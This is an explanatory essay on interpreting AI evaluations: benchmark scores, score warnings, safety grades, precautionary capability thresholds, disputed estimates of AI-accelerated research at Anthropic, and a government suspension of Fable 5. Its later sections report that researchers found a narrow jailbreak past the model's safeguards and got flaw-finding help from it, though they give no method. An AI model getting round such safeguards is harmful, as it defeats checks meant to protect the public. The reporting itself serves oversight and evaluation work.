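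Several interviewees didn't know what a score meant on its own. An engineer gave the example of a legal benchmark on which all the models score between 70% and 80%. Those scores might mean the models are ready to use, or that a firm should wait for 95%. It would help to know whether people score, say, 60% on the same questions. A policy researcher told Hardy and colleagues that policy depends on what a model can do in absolute terms, whereas benchmarks mostly show which model is better.

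People may claim to be more sceptical of benchmarks than they are at work. Hardy and colleagues labelled 10 interview passages as describing a decision based directly on a benchmark result, 14 as describing some influence and 2 as describing none. These are counts of passages, not people, but they suggest that more decisions are based on benchmarks than the developer's remark implies. The researchers found participants through their own contacts and social media, and three people can't represent policy readers in general.

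### What to print beside a score

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, designed a display that puts warnings next to published scores. Between February and April 2026 they interviewed 12 people (ten, according to the abstract) about what they needed to know. Five worked in policy, but three of them also ran evaluations, so only two were policy readers without a technical role.

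Everyone in the policy group wanted clear conclusions, because officials have little time to piece together technical details. The doctors in Zhelev's study who would read only a review's summary gave the same reason. The display offers four kinds of information about a score:

| Signal | What the reader learns |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether the testers published the settings that others need to repeat the test |
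| Completeness | How much of the expected documentation exists for the benchmark |
| Provenance | Whether the developer or an outsider reported the score, and the benchmark's known risks |
| Comparability | Whether different test set-ups or organisations give different scores |

Researchers can see the technical details. Other readers get sentences such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." They also get short notes on what each benchmark measures, its main caveat and its intended use.

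Reuel and colleagues applied the display to about 102,000 published results from 5,816 models. At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, so readers usually had no second score to check against. Where several organisations had reported comparable scores, the scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Scores for OpenAI's GPT-5 on one mathematics benchmark ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%.

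Some of this disagreement may be an artefact, because the software that matches different names for the same benchmark was right only 77% of the time in a check. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that the scores being compared may sometimes come from different benchmarks.

The signals help a reader decide whether to trust a number, but none of them is an error rate. An official who reads that a model passed a well-documented safety test that an outsider has repeated still doesn't know how many unsafe models would also have passed. Reuel and colleagues warn that developers may present complete paperwork as proof of a good test. Two policy interviewees praised the display, one because it saved time. But the researchers recruited interviewees through their own networks, showed them their own tool, and didn't test whether it helped anyone understand results better.

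The display also gives no grades and doesn't state whether a score is good enough, since that depends on the use and on local law. AILuminate, a benchmark that the industry consortium MLCommons launched in December 2024, does give grades. It tests how chatbots respond to hazardous requests and gives each one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent. There is a good case for this, because if a busy buyer will remember only one thing about a test, it is better for the testers to choose it than for the seller's marketing department to do so.

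A grade can sound more absolute than it is. A system earns "Good" if it gives between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many unsafe answers as a reference system. If the reference system gives unsafe answers to 2% of the test requests, "Good" covers rates from 1% to 3%, so one "Good" chatbot could give three times as many unsafe answers as another. A buyer might also take "Good" to mean safe enough for a school, which the testers never assessed.

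### A science quiz and scientific reasoning

A reader can understand a score and still draw too broad a conclusion from it. *Validating Claims About AI*, a 2025 policy brief from Stanford University, illustrates this with GPQA, a benchmark of 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A high score supports the claim that a model can answer hard exam questions in those subjects, but according to the brief, people often cite it as proof of general scientific reasoning. The brief advises policymakers to check whether a claim matches what the test measured.

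The physicians who recommended screening because of better survival figures made a similar mistake, since the figures were correct but didn't show whether screening reduced deaths. One researcher whom Hardy and colleagues interviewed had seen that models' scores on multiple-choice medical questions didn't reflect how well they did in clinical settings.

The broad claim about reasoning may well be true of today's models. AI has helped to settle a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI helping to build better AI). That is much better evidence of reasoning than a quiz score, so an official who had funded a research programme in 2025 because of GPQA alone would have been right partly by luck.

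### When a test can't rule out a danger

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards designed for models that could help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic hadn't established that Opus 4 could do this, but it applied the safeguards because it could no longer clearly rule out the danger, as it had for earlier models. In July 2025 OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI took the same approach to cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026.

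Weak models fail the tests, which makes it easy to clear them. A stronger model answers the test questions correctly, but this doesn't prove that a novice with its help could complete a weapon, and nobody can safely run that experiment in full. The result is then neither a clear positive nor a clear negative, and what happens next depends on the developer's rule:

| Evidence from the tests | Rule: act on proof of danger | Rule: act unless danger is ruled out |
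|---|---|---|
| Model clearly lacks the ability | Usual safeguards | Usual safeguards |
| Unclear | Usual safeguards | Stricter safeguards |
| Model clearly has the ability | Stricter safeguards | Stricter safeguards |

The rules differ only in the middle row, but more models land there as they improve.

The second rule implies that missing a danger is much worse than raising a false alarm. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has the dangerous ability. By the threshold formula, stricter safeguards are worthwhile if they do at least 19 times as much good on a dangerous model as harm on a harmless one. That seems plausible here, because the harm is mostly that biologists can't get answers to some legitimate questions, while the safeguards could save many lives. But the formula counts only the damage that the safeguards prevent, which is less than the full damage of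 an attack. If they stop only half of the dangerous uses, or if an attacker can use another company's unprotected model, the benefit shrinks and the threshold rises.

"We can't rule it out" is also vague. It could describe a 1% or a 40% chance, and someone outside the company can't tell which. A reader who thinks OpenAI's "High" label means the model has been found able to help make weapons has misread it, much as a judge might misread "high risk" to mean that a person will probably reoffend. If every new model gets the label, it also stops distinguishing between them.

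The interviews showed that judges expect more blame for releasing someone than for detaining them. Fear of blame for a missed danger may make AI companies cautious too, but they also have reasons to be less cautious. They lose customers to competitors when their filters block harmless requests, and they would bear only part of the harm from a disaster. It is therefore reassuring that companies chose the stricter rule in these cases, although each company also decided for itself when the rule applied.

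### A speed-up just below the line

Anthropic has also set a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The company reaches it when AI lets it make two years of progress in one year. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic plans by then to monitor everything that happens in its own AI development and to have made its models much harder to steal.

In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, judged that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support the company's conclusion. Part of the evidence was a survey on the use of Anthropic's models, which METR thought revealed little about the overall risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions, and METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

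Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) followed in August. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate of the speed-up just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

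In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed a threshold meant as an early warning.

The figure of 1.97 fits both readings, since it is less than 2 and also about 2. The public wording was accurate, but readers could not tell from it whether the company's estimate was 1.2 or 1.97. Investors read in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) that the models were showing "early signs" of accelerating research. A journalist who had seen the private estimate would probably have chosen stronger words.

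The uncertainty matters more than the difference between 1.97 and 2. METR spent 11 weeks on a wider study of the company's internal data. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes its main estimate from benchmark scores, which is that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate dates from October, so it isn't a direct check on what Anthropic knew in August. If we treat the interval as a rough probability distribution, the chance that the true figure was above 2 is about 40%. At 40%, the precautions make sense if they do at least 1.5 times as much good when the line has been crossed as they do harm when it hasn't.

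If Anthropic had applied the rule it used for biological weapons in 2025, "plausible" would have been enough. The two thresholds are in different parts of its policy, and the company may have good reasons to treat them differently. Still, the choice of rule affected the interpretation at least as much as the data did.

Other readers put the speed-up lower or drew firmer conclusions. The philosopher Toby Ord notes that one of the models, Mythos, came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that, he gets a speed-up of about 1.4, according to 80,000 Hours. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that Anthropic redacted METR's main evidence and left only the benchmark scores. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from her colleagues' study that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the line already.

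Outsiders can't settle how much AI development at Anthropic has sped up, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both METR's researchers and Anthropic's staff were very unsure how to put it together. Overall, METR judged that progress was about twice as fast as before, but wouldn't be surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and would help others to go faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. That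 is a real danger, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement, which was itself based on the data Anthropic agreed to share.

Later in November, Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing that it had crossed the threshold. It based this on the pace of progress and what it expected from its next models. The filing doesn't show who was right about August, because a forecast about future models isn't evidence of what the July models had done.

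### The withdrawal of Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic says it can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 went to the general public, with filters to stop people from using those abilities.

Before Fable 5's release, the US government, the UK's AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours trying to get around its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, nobody found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. The company warned at launch that people would find narrower jailbreaks.

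Three days later the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past the safeguards. They had used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, show how an attacker could exploit one. On the evening of 12 June the government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from both models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

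The government cited its national security powers. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the concern, and officials had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Most of what is known about the case comes from Anthropic, which was losing business and had an interest in showing that the order was a mistake.

There is a reasonable case for acting quickly. Only safeguards kept Fable 5's users from the abilities of Mythos 5, and someone had got past them within days, despite all the earlier testing. Officials may not have known on 12 June how much further the method could go. They could reverse a suspension, but not a serious attack. Suppose they saw a 2% chance that the method would unlock the dangerous abilities. Suspending the models would then be right if the good it did in that case was at least 49 times the harm it did otherwise. An attack on a power grid or a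 bank might well be that much worse than a few weeks without a product.

Part of Anthropic's objection was that the report proved little. If almost every model has narrow jailbreaks, finding one hardly changes the odds that the safeguards are badly flawed. Suppose people quickly find a narrow jailbreak in 95% of models with sound safeguards and 99% of models with unsound ones. The discovery then has a likelihood ratio of 1.04, about the same as a positive result on the shoulder test in the first section. The company argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases by every leading developer.

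Anthropic also compared Fable 5 with weaker models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many of them could find the same flaws, including Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. All eight models Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the one flaw. What the Amazon researchers obtained from Fable 5 would therefore have given an attacker nothing that other models didn't already offer.

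This is the strongest argument against the order, because Anthropic already had some of these results on 12 June and mentioned them in its statement that day. Government testers could presumably have repeated the comparison quickly. A suspicious result would then have led to a second test before the drastic step, as a positive mammogram leads to a scan before surgery. But the results cover only what the Amazon researchers got out of the model, and can't prove that a skilled attacker using the same method would have got no more. Anthropic says the method exposed none of Mythos 5's special abilities, but outsiders can't check this.

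The suspension also hurt security, since the partners who used Mythos 5 to defend their systems lost it too. Officials may have had options short of barring all foreign nationals, such as giving the company a day or two to block the method. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to stop unsafe releases, but it wants a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

A year earlier, Anthropic had itself acted because it couldn't rule out a danger. Its position in June wasn't necessarily inconsistent with that, because the evidence needed depends on the action. Extra filters block some answers, whereas withdrawing a model deprives users of it entirely, so withdrawal needs stronger evidence. The harm was also much easier to see than that of needless detention, because Fable 5's users, whom Anthropic put at hundreds of millions, knew at once that they had lost it.

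Over the next two weeks Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon on a new filter, which it says blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic doesn't say how many more, and even a small increase could matter because malicious requests are presumably rare. Suppose that 100 of every million programming requests are malicious, and that a filter catches 99 of them but also stops 0.5% of the rest:

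| Per million requests | Malicious | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 99 | about 5,000 |
| Allowed | 1 | about 994,900 |

Only about 2% of the blocked requests would be malicious. Blocking them all can still be worthwhile, because a false positive does little harm here. Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, a weaker model that can handle most routine work. Anthropic had deliberately set its filters to block many probably harmless requests, with a larger safety margin for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

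The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Anthropic doesn't say whether officials had come to agree that the original report was minor or were just satisfied with the new filter. It says researchers at CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, examined the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If that is right, it suggests the first alarm was false, but we have only Anthropic's account of CAISI's view.

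Anthropic is drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily people can find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon method would score low on at least the first measure. A shared scale might stop officials from treating every jailbreak as equally alarming, though the companies drafting it also sell the models it would apply to. Scoring a new jailbreak requires comparison tests, so officials would still have to decide whether to leave the model online while they wait for the results.
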